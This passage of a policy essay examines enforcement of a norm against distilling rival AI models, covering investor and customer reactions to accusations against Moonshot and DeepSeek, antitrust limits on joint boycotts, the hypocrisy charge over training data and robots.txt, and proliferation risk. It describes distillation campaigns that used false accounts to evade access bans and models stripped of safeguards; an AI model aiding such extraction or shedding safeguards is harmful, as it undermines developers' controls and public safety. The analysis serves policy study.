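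Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said Anthropic would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Under the rule Bendor and Swistak describe, a bystander that cooperates with an offender loses its own standing. Anthropic instead stood to gain the business OpenAI had given up. Anthropic didn't explain its decision, but State of AI suggests two possible reasons: Claude is the most heavily used model family in Cursor, and a ban would have meant enforcing Anthropic's terms "against its own landlord".

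Anthropic had been much stricter in June 2025, when it gave Windsurf, another coding company, less than five days' notice before cutting its access to Claude. Nobody had accused Windsurf of distillation, but OpenAI was thinking of buying it. These decisions fit commercial rivalry better than a shared rule about training on other companies' outputs.

### Customers and cloud providers

Moonshot's sales grew after Anthropic accused it in February. CFi.CN's *Moonshot AI完成35亿融资 估值飙至350亿美元* (2026) puts its annual recurring revenue at $200 million in April and $300 million in June. Daily sales rose at least sixfold after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the same month the White House accused it of distilling Claude to build that model. Sales might have grown faster without the accusations, but customers did not leave in large numbers.

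Some American businesses also kept using the accused companies' models. In March 2026, about a month after Anthropic accused Moonshot, Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Critics mostly faulted Cursor for not saying at first whose model it had started from. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. Anthropic had not yet accused Alibaba, so his remark isn't evidence that Airbnb overlooked distillation, but it shows what a customer would give up by boycotting a distiller.

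Most customers have no grievance against a distiller, just as Robin Williams's audiences had none against him. Distillation may even give them a better model for less money. A boycott is also nearly pointless if the model is open-weight, because a business that runs it on its own computers may already pay the developer nothing.

A distiller has more to fear from its customers if it deceives them, as Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did. A bank that doesn't care how a model was trained will still care if its supplier secretly forwards confidential documents to another company. Accusers who want customers to leave a distiller would probably do better to publicise such deception than the number of exchanges the distiller collected.

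Cloud providers could make an open-weight model harder to use by refusing to host it, but they make money from whatever their customers want to run. In January 2025 Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its Azure cloud service. News reports at the time said Microsoft was also investigating whether people linked to DeepSeek had improperly taken data from OpenAI, in which Microsoft was a major investor. Amazon also began offering R1. If Microsoft would host a suspected copy of its own partner's work, other cloud providers are unlikely to refuse one out of disapproval alone.

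### Investors

Moonshot's valuation is the most detailed evidence of how investors responded. The figures in the table come from TMTPost's *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍*, CFi.CN and TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026). Several of the figures rely on unnamed sources.

| Date | Event | Moonshot's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | | $4.3 billion |
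| February 2026 | Anthropic accuses Moonshot | |
| May | A $2 billion funding round nears completion | Over $20 billion |
| June | Moonshot opens another round | $30 billion, before new money |
| 22 July | The White House accuses Moonshot | |
| Late July | Moonshot raises $3.5 billion | $35 billion |
| Early August | Moonshot seeks a last round before going public | $50 billion, before new money |

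Investors therefore valued Moonshot about eight times as highly in late July as in December. Moonshot had set out to raise only $1 billion to $2 billion in the July round. DeepSeek, another accused company, was also in demand. *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was seeking a valuation of $59 billion.

These numbers can't show how much effect the accusations had. Kimi K3 would have attracted investors anyway because it came close to the best American models, and some investors had probably committed their money before the White House accused Moonshot. The accusations may have kept the price down. But to deter a distiller, the loss of reputation would have to outweigh the gains from distillation. If the White House is right about how Moonshot built K3, investors were paying partly for the results of distillation.

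xAI's case is harder to read because it is only one part of SpaceX. The owners of Cursor's maker agreed in June to take $60 billion in SpaceX shares, less than two months after Musk's testimony, so the admission evidently did not put them off. Alibaba earns most of its money from online shopping and cloud computing, and a poor reputation among AI developers would barely affect its results.

All the figures for Moonshot predate September, when Ruberry reported OpenAI's accusation and three American agencies published their advisory. Moonshot's plan to sell shares in Hong Kong could make such accusations matter more, because a company going public has to tell investors about serious legal risks. Those investors would probably worry more about American sanctions than about whether Moonshot had acted honourably.

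### Governments

Governments can penalize a distiller much more heavily than a rival can. GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI* reports that in July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the administration would look into whether Chinese companies were stealing intellectual property, and that it had "the ability to sanction them because of this theft". In mid-November Hansen was still urging the US government to adopt sanctions for distillation.

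IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from a Washington think tank, argues that detecting distillers won't deter them unless somebody also penalises them. The accused companies presumably knew they were breaking the terms of service, but did it anyway because the expected penalty was trivial compared with the value of what they took. The later record supports this, since Anthropic reported much larger campaigns by Moonshot and DeepSeek after it had named them. IAPS recommends the Entity List, the trade restrictions that AEI also favours, partly because of how other companies would respond. A listing would warn cloud providers, chip distributors and equipment suppliers that dealing with the company carried a legal risk, which would give them a reason to avoid it whatever they thought of distillation.

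But sanctions deter a company only if it can avoid them by behaving well. *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026; the figure is in Singapore dollars) reports that a White House official also accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. A Chinese developer gains nothing by giving up distillation if it expects to lose access to American technology anyway, because of the chips it uses or because it is Chinese. Washington would have to say which conduct puts a company on the list and what the company could do to get off it.

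### Researchers and the open letter

Researchers can withhold respect from a distiller and refuse to work for it, which matters because AI companies compete hard for talent. Developers were quick to condemn the Llama3-V team, whose copying anyone could check, but when the White House accused Moonshot, some researchers defended the company. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that they pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some praised K3's technical innovations. No public figures appear to show whether the accused companies have found it harder to hire.

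Two days after the White House's accusation, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter defending open-weight models. They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral. The administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models. The Commerce Department had considered blocking access to Chinese developers' software the year before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026).

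Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter mostly about the benefits of open weights, devotes one paragraph to distillation. The signatories call it "a widely used technique for model improvement, evaluation, and validation" and part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. They ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They concede that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns", and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address these. They do not mention Moonshot or any other accused company.

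The paragraph is hard to reconcile with the permission version of the norm, but it doesn't rule out the access version, at least where false accounts are illegal. Bystanders who disagree about whether an act is an offence won't reliably punish it. These bystanders include many of the companies a distiller most needs, such as chipmakers, cloud providers and the sites that host models.

Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 organisations that had signed by 3 August. They include Amazon, SpaceX, Google and OpenAI, although Google and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. A signature doesn't prove that a company agrees with every paragraph, and many signatories probably cared mainly about preventing a ban on open weights. They also had commercial reasons to sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up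 in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips.

Anthropic did not sign, and it drew some of the criticism that might otherwise have gone to distillers. The Next Web quotes Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, who found the absent names "far more interesting" than the signatures. Anthropic replied that it had never sought a ban on open-weight models, but wanted to stop industrial-scale distillation and require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models. An AI developer that accuses others can suffer for it, as Joe Rogan did in comedy, because it risks appearing to want to suppress cheaper competitors.

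### Does an accusation help at home?

When a leading American company accuses a Chinese developer of copying it, the accusation also suggests that the developer is a serious rival. Chinese customers and investors may see an accusation from the White House as a move in a trade dispute and rally to the accused company. Observers hailed K3 as another "DeepSeek moment", evidence that Chinese developers could keep up despite American export controls. Moonshot raised its $3.5 billion during the dispute.

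However, the enthusiasm began with K3's performance, and the sales and funding figures don't show that the accusation added to it. An accusation of copying could also hurt national pride, because it implies that Chinese engineers did not earn their success. DeepSeek apparently saw some value in a reputation for original work, since it denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs. A Chinese rival or an independent Chinese researcher would be a more damaging accuser than Anthropic, because neither could be dismissed as an agent of American policy.

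### The Fashion Originators' Guild

If one company's sanctions are too weak, developers might try to act together to punish distillers. The Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of dress designers and manufacturers, tried this in the 1930s, when copyists could have cheap versions of an expensive dress on sale within days. Its members refused to supply any shop that stocked copies.

The Guild had great power over shops. In 1936 its members sold more than 60% of the women's garments that wholesaled at $10.75 or more. Over 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut off their supplies. Members registered their designs with the Guild, which sent inspectors into shops to look for copies. A retailer accused of stocking a copy could take the case to a Guild tribunal and then appeal. The Guild circulated the names of uncooperative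 shops on red cards, audited its members' books and heavily fined those who sold to a red-carded shop.

The Guild worked much like the self-governing institutions Elinor Ostrom studied. It watched for violations, provided a way to settle disputes and, as Bendor and Swistak's theory requires, punished members who failed to punish others. But the Federal Trade Commission ordered it to stop, and in 1941 the Supreme Court upheld the order. Justice Hugo Black treated the Guild's enforcement system as part of the offence, describing the Guild as an "extra-governmental agency" with its own tribunals for trying and punishing people. The Court added that even if state law had made copying a wrong, competitors could not combine to suppress it by boycott.

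Courts have since become more willing to consider the reasons for a joint refusal to deal. In a 1985 case about a cooperative of stationery retailers, the Supreme Court declined to treat an expulsion as automatically illegal when the group had no market power. A year later, it explained that automatic illegality was mainly for powerful firms that boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. An agreement by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google not to supply any business that used Kimi would be much like that kind of boycott.

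Each company may still refuse on its own to supply a business it distrusts, as OpenAI did with Cursor, provided it isn't abusing a monopoly. The legal danger comes from agreeing with other companies to refuse. Several companies that separately close a distiller's accounts are probably safe, but if they met beforehand to discuss the distiller, a plaintiff could use the meeting as evidence of an agreement. Agreeing to punish bystanders is especially risky. If developers agreed to shun Anthropic for supplying Cursor, they would be doing much the same thing as the Guild.

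### Sharing information

Companies face much less legal risk in exchanging information about distillers if each decides for itself how to respond. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working through the Frontier Model Forum to detect suspicious mass queries. The Forum's February brief does not set out a procedure for sharing evidence or any penalties. IAPS describes the sharing as ad hoc and wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set up a permanent system that also includes smaller developers, cloud platforms and companies that resell access to many models.

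Sokhansanj proposes an antitrust safe harbour, a rule that specified conduct does not break competition law. Congress could create one for cooperation against distillation, or the antitrust authorities could issue guidance based on an exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That exemption lets private companies share technical signs of a cyber threat, and defences against it, for security purposes. A developer could probably use it to tell others which internet addresses and request patterns a network of false accounts had used.

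The Act fits the access version of the norm much better than the permission version. Its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, and an honest customer who trains on a model's answers would be hard to describe as a danger to the developer's computers. The Act also does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists. Developers would therefore have to be careful about sharing the names of suspected distillers, who are also customers, and could not use the exemption to agree on a punishment.

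Congress let the exemption lapse in the autumn of 2025 before reviving it, and the extension that Sokhansanj described in July ran only until 30 September 2026. Unless Congress has renewed it, developers have less certain protection. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems, but this does not prevent a private company from suing. A reseller that lost its accounts with three developers in the same week might well sue, and the developers would then have to show that each had made its own decision.

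## Does the charge of hypocrisy weaken the norm?

When American AI companies complain about distillation, critics often reply that the same companies built their models by copying other people's work. Futurism, a technology news site, wrote that "the hypocrisy of Google's accusations was palpable", because Google had trained its own models on material it scraped from the internet without paying copyright holders. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reported a similar criticism from Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. He called Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba a "kick away the ladder" tactic, meaning that Anthropic was trying to stop others from advancing the way it had. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying transcripts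 of conversations with Claude.

The charge is an argument with three premises:

- AI companies trained their models on other people's work without permission.
- Training on an AI company's outputs without permission is the same kind of act.
- Nobody has standing to condemn others for what they do themselves.

If all three are true, AI companies have no standing to condemn distillation. The charge of hypocrisy could then weaken the norm by persuading the people who would have to punish distillers, though it would not make distillation fair or harmless.

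### What the companies copied

AI companies mostly don't deny training on copyrighted work without permission, but argue that they didn't need it. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) describes an April court filing in which Anthropic said that it had trained Claude on song lyrics and a vast amount of other copyrighted material, and that this was fair use.

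In 2025, Anthropic also agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement pays about $3,000 a book and covers more than 482,000 books, about 91% of which authors or publishers have claimed. Another judge, William Alsup, had earlier ruled that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate sites.

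Courts disagree about the training itself. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another federal judge in California ruled on Meta's use of books (Ohio State University Libraries, *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence 2026 Update*, 2026). According to the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026), that judge said such training is usually not fair use, but Meta won because the authors' lawyers argued their case poorly. The Third Circuit's September decision against Ross was the first American appellate ruling on the question, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, but Ross's system did not generate text.

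The most closely watched case combines more than a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI, including those of the Authors Guild and the *New York Times*. Outsiders have filed 52 briefs, of which 26 support the plaintiffs, 18 support OpenAI and eight are neutral (Albanese, 2026, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The Justice Department has urged the court to treat training as fair use. Publishers in the case are asserting rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). As of early November, the judge had not yet heard oral argument.

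Anthropic's dispute with music publishers is also unresolved. At an October hearing, the judge called its fair use arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). In November, a judge dismissed publishers' claims over the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend their complaint (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). Harfield (2026) counted eight new AI copyright suits that month in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

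The companies may win most of these cases. A victory would show that they broke no law, but they would still have trained on the work without asking. Distillers could also argue that they broke no law, since the law gives developers little protection against the training itself.

### Robots.txt

Since the 1990s, website owners have been able to post a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated crawlers should not fetch and can single out crawlers by name. The file doesn't block crawlers, so this norm works only if the people who run them choose to respect it. How AI companies treat robots.txt therefore shows how they behave when someone else depends on a norm without much legal protection.

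Many website owners have begun to use robots.txt to refuse AI crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets and found that in about a year, owners had fully restricted more than 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in one dataset, C4. But OpenAI did not announce the name of its training crawler until August 2023, after it had released GPT-4. Before then, owners who wanted to refuse OpenAI in particular did not know which name to put in the file.

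Compliance with robots.txt depends on the type of crawler. Kim and colleagues (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025) changed the robots.txt files on their university's websites and watched 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. Bots were less likely to obey stricter instructions, and crawlers for AI search tools rarely checked the file at all. Liu and colleagues (*Somesite I Used To Crawl*, 2025) found that most large companies' AI crawlers respected the file, but most crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants did not. Both studies rely mainly on the names bots report, so they could miss a company that crawls under a false name.

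The evidence suggests that the largest AI developers now mostly honour website owners' explicit refusals when they collect training data, but that they had already trained successful models on pages whose owners had no practical way to refuse. It doesn't support a blanket charge that AI developers ignore website owners.

### Is distillation the same kind of act?

AI companies point to four differences between what they did and what distillers do. One is that distillers accepted terms of service that forbid distillation, whereas a company that crawls a public web page usually hasn't promised its owner anything. This difference matters because breaking a promise is itself wrong. But critics can reply that the companies made no promise to authors because they never asked them for permission, which doesn't help the companies' case. Some websites do have terms against scraping. Reddit sued Anthropic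 in 2025, alleging that Anthropic had broken its user agreement and that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after the company said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputed the claims.

The companies' terms also give them weaker grounds for complaint than they need. Sokhansanj objects that if every breach of terms counts as theft, "the concept has no limiting principle". Anthropic's terms may not bind a company that only buys Claude's answers from a data vendor. To condemn that company, Anthropic would have to say that it is wrong to learn from someone else's work without consent, which is the complaint authors have made about Anthropic.

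The use of false accounts is a better reason to treat the cases differently. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that the problem with the Chinese campaigns is "less the distillation and more the means of attack". A company that has banned a distiller has explicitly refused it access, whereas a newspaper that puts an article on the open web lets strangers read it.

Critics can answer that Anthropic also obtained material by improper means. Downloading a book from a pirate site involves no lie to the author, but it bypasses the requirement to buy or borrow a copy. Alsup's ruling treated Anthropic much as the access version of the norm would treat a distiller, accepting the training but condemning the way the company got the books. Some AI companies have allegedly hidden their identities too. In August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare reported that the AI search company Perplexity had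 disguised its crawlers as an ordinary browser to reach sites that had refused them. Perplexity denied wrongdoing. It would be unfair to blame every developer, since OpenAI's crawler stopped when told to in the same tests.

Developers also argue that a distilled model competes directly with its teacher, whereas a chatbot doesn't replace a novel. Competition of this kind counted heavily against Ross. But the argument holds better for novels than for some other kinds of writing. A model trained on a programmers' question-and-answer site can answer the questions that used to bring people there, and people who get news summaries from a chatbot may not visit a newspaper's site. According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation made a similar distinction in its brief in the OpenAI case. It accepted that training ChatGPT was probably fair use, but not that the chatbot could fetch web pages and reproduce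 them in its answers.

Nobody has yet established how much AI replaces human writing in general. The judge in the OpenAI case struck out a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human ones, after OpenAI's lawyers said the study's author had failed to disclose a conflict of interest over funding. Albanese reports that the author denies the conflict, though the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion to strike the study.

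The companies' defence of training makes it harder for them to insist that distillation is different from what they do. OpenAI published an excerpt from a brief in which a trade association says that works used in training are "not copied to be consumed or distributed" but analysed. A distiller could describe its use of ChatGPT's answers in the same words.

Finally, a distilled model may lack the safeguards of the model it was trained on. Training on a novel doesn't raise this problem, because a novel has no safeguards. Critics doubt the motive, since a company that warns of danger to the public also gains if its competitors have to stop distilling. Sokhansanj also considers the danger unproven. Those are good reasons to demand evidence, but they don't make the complaint hypocritical. A developer that took books without asking can still be careful about what its models help people do. Its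 complaint about safeguards would be hypocritical only if it released poorly guarded models itself.

### Does a hypocrite lose the standing to blame?

In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), an essay on who may condemn terrorists, the philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished three ways to answer a critic. The accused can deny the act, argue that it was justified or excusable, or challenge the critic's standing to condemn it. Distillers and their defenders have used all three. DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, Musk testified that distillation was general practice, and Tian accused Anthropic of trying to deny others the means it had used to get ahead.

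Cohen also wrote that a critic can lose standing either by having done something similar or by sharing responsibility for the act, for example by leaving the accused no acceptable alternative. Chinese developers could make the second complaint against Anthropic as well as the first, because it refuses to sell them access and then condemns them for getting it by deception. But they could have trained their models without Claude, and losing a commercial advantage is much less serious than the desperate situations Cohen had in mind.

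In *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010), R. Jay Wallace explained what is wrong with hypocritical blame. Blame exposes people to disapproval, which everyone has an interest in avoiding. Anyone who blames others therefore commits to examining their own conduct by the same standard. Hypocrites don't do this, and so protect themselves from disapproval while exposing others to it, as if their own interests mattered more. On this account, hypocrites can regain their standing to blame by criticising themselves too.

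Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller developed a related view in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018). They argue that the right to blame rests on the moral equality of persons, and that people forfeit this right if they are disposed, without good reason, to blame others but not themselves for breaking a particular rule. They lose it only for that rule, so someone who is hypocritical about tax evasion may still condemn an assault.

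This limit matters for distillation because the norm has several versions. A developer that trains on books without permission and sees nothing wrong with it has little standing to enforce the version that requires permission. It may still condemn the use of false accounts, unless it also deceives people to get data. Anthropic's use of pirate sites makes its position awkward even on this point. The settlement compensates authors, but it isn't the self-criticism that Wallace asks for, and Anthropic still maintains that the training itself needed no permission.

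Some philosophers doubt that hypocrites lose standing to blame. Macalester Bell argued in *The Standing to Blame: A Critique* (2013) that blame has several purposes, such as drawing attention to a wrong and standing up for its victims, and that a hypocrite's blame can still serve them. Anthropic's reports fit this view well. In them, Anthropic told DeepSeek's customers that DeepSeek had allegedly passed their data to an American competitor, which is useful to know whatever Anthropic did with books.

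Even those who accept the standing requirement agree that a critic's lack of standing doesn't change whether the original act was wrong. If opening thousands of accounts under false names is wrong, it remains wrong when Anthropic complains about it, and someone with a better record is entitled to make the same complaint.

The charge of hypocrisy resembles the legal doctrine of unclean hands, under which a court may refuse an injunction to a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter. The law firm McKool Smith reports that Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, pleaded unclean hands when film studios sued it for copyright infringement. A distiller could try the same defence against Anthropic or OpenAI, but it would probably fail. Courts generally require the plaintiff's misconduct to be closely connected to the claim, and downloading pirated novels has little to do with a competitor's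 use of false accounts.

### Do people punish less when the accuser is a hypocrite?

Philosophers can tell developers whether a distiller ought to escape blame, but whether it will escape punishment depends on how people react to the distiller. Psychologists have mostly studied how people react to the hypocrite instead.

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argues that hypocrites annoy people because their condemnation sends a false signal. Somebody who condemns cheating implies that they don't cheat. In one of the paper's five studies, 619 participants read stories about wrongdoing, such as a student cheating on an exam or an athlete taking drugs. The researchers varied whether a character condemned the act and whether participants learned how that character behaved. Condemnation made the character seem more trustworthy and likeable, but only when participants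 weren't told how the character behaved.

In later studies, participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who had lied about behaving well. But they did not think badly of "honest hypocrites", who condemned something while admitting that they sometimes did it themselves. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not help. If AI companies face the same reaction, they would do better to acknowledge how they obtained their training data than to present themselves as defenders of creative work, and a general admission that no company is perfect would achieve little.

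These experiments measured what people thought of the accuser, which may not affect how they treat the accused. People can dislike Anthropic and still refuse to buy from a company that lied to its customers. *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (Chow and Levin, 2024) comes closer to the question. In its survey experiments, Americans read about their government's criticism of another country, and some also read a reply from that country pointing to American misconduct. The reply reduced support for the American position and for punishing the other country. The effect was strongest when the American misconduct was similar and recent, and it depended little on which country replied.

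If this carries over to AI, a Chinese developer can weaken an American accusation by replying with a charge of hypocrisy, even among Americans who don't trust the developer. The reply would be more effective the more distillation and training on books seem alike. But the survey respondents were judging governments, not companies, and their answers had no consequences for them. A cloud provider deciding whether to host a model has revenue at stake and may give little thought to hypocrisy.

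There appears to be no published survey on whether people would punish a distiller less after hearing about the accuser's own training data. The American government's behaviour suggests that the charge of hypocrisy has limited force. It has defended AI training as fair use while accusing Chinese companies of theft, and officials evidently saw no need to choose between these positions. They had strategic reasons to act against Chinese competitors, which can outweigh the embarrassment of seeming inconsistent.

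### Honour among thieves needs few witnesses

Nineteenth-century American publishers show that a norm can survive among hypocrites. Harper and Holt followed trade courtesy although both had reprinted foreign authors without permission, so neither could use this to embarrass the other.

AI developers such as OpenAI and Google could agree not to distil each other's models, so far as antitrust law allows. Both have trained on other people's writing, so neither could hold that against the other, and they would not need those writers' approval to keep the agreement. A developer can also close a distiller's account to protect itself, without anyone's approval or any claim to moral authority.

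The comparison is less reassuring when the norm depends on outsiders. The courtesy publishers could punish one another without help, but an AI developer can do little beyond closing a distiller's accounts unless customers, researchers and cloud providers also act. Many of them have nothing of their own that the norm would protect, so they need to believe it is fair or have some other reason to enforce it. A hypocritical accuser makes the norm look like a way to protect the companies that created it.

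The publishers had the same difficulty with outsiders such as Lovell, who answered complaints by pointing to the publishers' own history of reprinting. The law the publishers finally got from Congress protected foreign authors as well as American publishers. Outsiders had more reason to support a rule against copying once it no longer exempted the publishers' own copying.

It is also hard to find an accuser whom nobody can call a hypocrite. Microsoft has advertised that its MAI-Thinking-1 model was trained "with absolutely zero distillation", according to Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work* (2026), which quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division. Microsoft could therefore condemn distillation without having done it, at least for that model. But in 2024 Suleyman described material on the open web as "freeware" that anyone could copy, so writers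 would still see an inconsistency. Newspapers and novelists have a stronger claim to consistency, but little reason to defend OpenAI. Gizmodo imagines editors at small-town papers taking some satisfaction in the AI companies' complaints.

The charge of hypocrisy therefore most weakens the permission version of the norm, where the accuser's conduct is most like the distiller's and the potential enforcers are already sceptical. It does less to weaken the access version, which even critics of the companies, such as Lambert and Sokhansanj, support.

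### Could the companies answer the charge?

A developer could most easily answer the charge of hypocrisy by narrowing its complaint. If it condemned only false accounts and evasion of bans, it would no longer be denying others the freedom it took for itself. It would have to follow the same rule, which means obeying robots.txt, respecting bans and logins on other people's websites, and not buying data that it knows someone obtained by deception. Outsiders could check some of this from server logs. The developer would give up the moral complaint against rivals that distil its models openly, although it could still refuse to serve them.

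Paying creators would address the charge more directly. The Association of American Publishers and its allies told the court in the OpenAI case that licensing is "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable". Some AI companies already license material from news organisations and other large publishers. A company that paid for everything it trained on could enforce the permission version of the norm without hypocrisy, because it would be asking distillers to do only what it had done itself.

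Licensing the text they train on would be very expensive for AI companies, and they also have a legal reason to resist. If they said that training morally requires permission, plaintiffs would quote them in pending copyright cases. Deals with a few large publishers leave out most of the people whose writing is on the web, just as the courtesy publishers paid only selected authors. Anthropic's settlement is a poor substitute for licensing because it compensates authors for pirated copies after a lawsuit. Bystanders may reasonably give a company less credit for paying after being sued than for asking first.

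Developers could also let others learn from their models on stated terms, such as by selling distillation licences, allowing academic research without a special request, or permitting anyone to distil a model once it was a year old. This would resemble the companies' position on human writing, that others may learn from it even when its owner would prefer they didn't. It would also give universities and start-ups a reason to support the norm, because they would have a permission that they could lose. Anthropic already calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", so it would not have to change its view of the technique.

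Open distillation carries risks that licensing books does not. A year-old model may still be able to help with a cyberattack, and a licence holder could publish a student model without safeguards. The developer could make safeguards a condition of the licence, but it would then have to check them. It would also have to decide whether to let companies in China apply. If it excluded them, they could still say that Anthropic learned from the whole world's writing, including China's, but would not let them learn from Claude at any price.

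## Would the norm slow the spread of dangerous capabilities?

AI companies object to distillation partly on grounds of public safety. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that prevent people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems. A foreign developer could pass the unguarded model to its country's armed forces, or publish it for anyone to download. On this argument, a norm against distillation would slow proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to more actors. That requires all of the following to be true:

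- Distillation makes a rival's model substantially more capable.
- The improvement extends to dangerous skills, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons.
- The teacher's safeguards don't carry over to the student.
- The distiller releases the student openly, or a state uses it.
- A norm would prevent or delay at least some of this.

### How much distillation adds

In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the accused companies' development work. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, not from measured improvements in the companies' models.

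The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, compares the best American and Chinese models in its October 2026 paper, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, using an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then widened to about 9 by that November. SCSP is more careful about the cause, and warns that this convergence "does not establish causation" because benchmarks can't separate the effects of distillation from those of good Chinese engineering. The gap also grew during 2025, when, by the agencies' account, more of the accused companies were taking up distillation, which doesn't fit a simple story that distillation narrows the gap.

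Toner told the Senate that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up with American ones. Toner thought several other factors mattered at least as much, and described Chinese scientists and engineers as genuinely innovative.

Nathan Lambert tried to estimate the benefit in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February accusations. Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens an exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, compared with 20 billion in the dataset Lambert's team used to fine-tune Olmo 3. Lambert thought this could meaningfully improve a model, but did not consider it crucial. Anthropic later reported much larger campaigns. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges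 would come to at least 1.5 trillion tokens, although Alibaba used some of the exchanges for ordinary engineering help.

Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest recorded exchanges of the three companies, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. This suggests that a company can build powerful models with little distillation. The argument has weakened since July, because Anthropic has now attributed over 12 million exchanges in a single fortnight to DeepSeek. Anthropic's logs also don't show what DeepSeek collected from other American models.

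Distillation may matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because a model trained that way has to learn from its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models, argues that Chinese developers use distilled data mainly to get a model started, and that the large gains come afterwards. They could manage without it, though less efficiently, since DeepSeek trained one reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone. They could also pay experts to write examples, as American developers do, but that would cost far more.

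Distillation can still give a developer a valuable start. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert expects it to help most when a developer moves into a field where American models are far ahead, such as advanced physics. A teacher model can also write problems for the student model to practise on, and Anthropic reported that some distillers wanted to use Claude for this.

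The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because there was too little time. Moonshot released K3 37 days after Fable 5 came out, which might be long enough to add some of Claude's answers late in training, but hardly long enough to build a model around them.

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of distillation, at least for small models. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on reasoning traces from three commercial models, then tested it on school math word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

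| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The traces helped a lot with the school problems. On the harder ones, they added only about one to five points beyond what the student had gained from questions and answers alone. The starting scores are so low that the original model was probably failing to answer in the expected format, so part of the improvement may come from learning that format.

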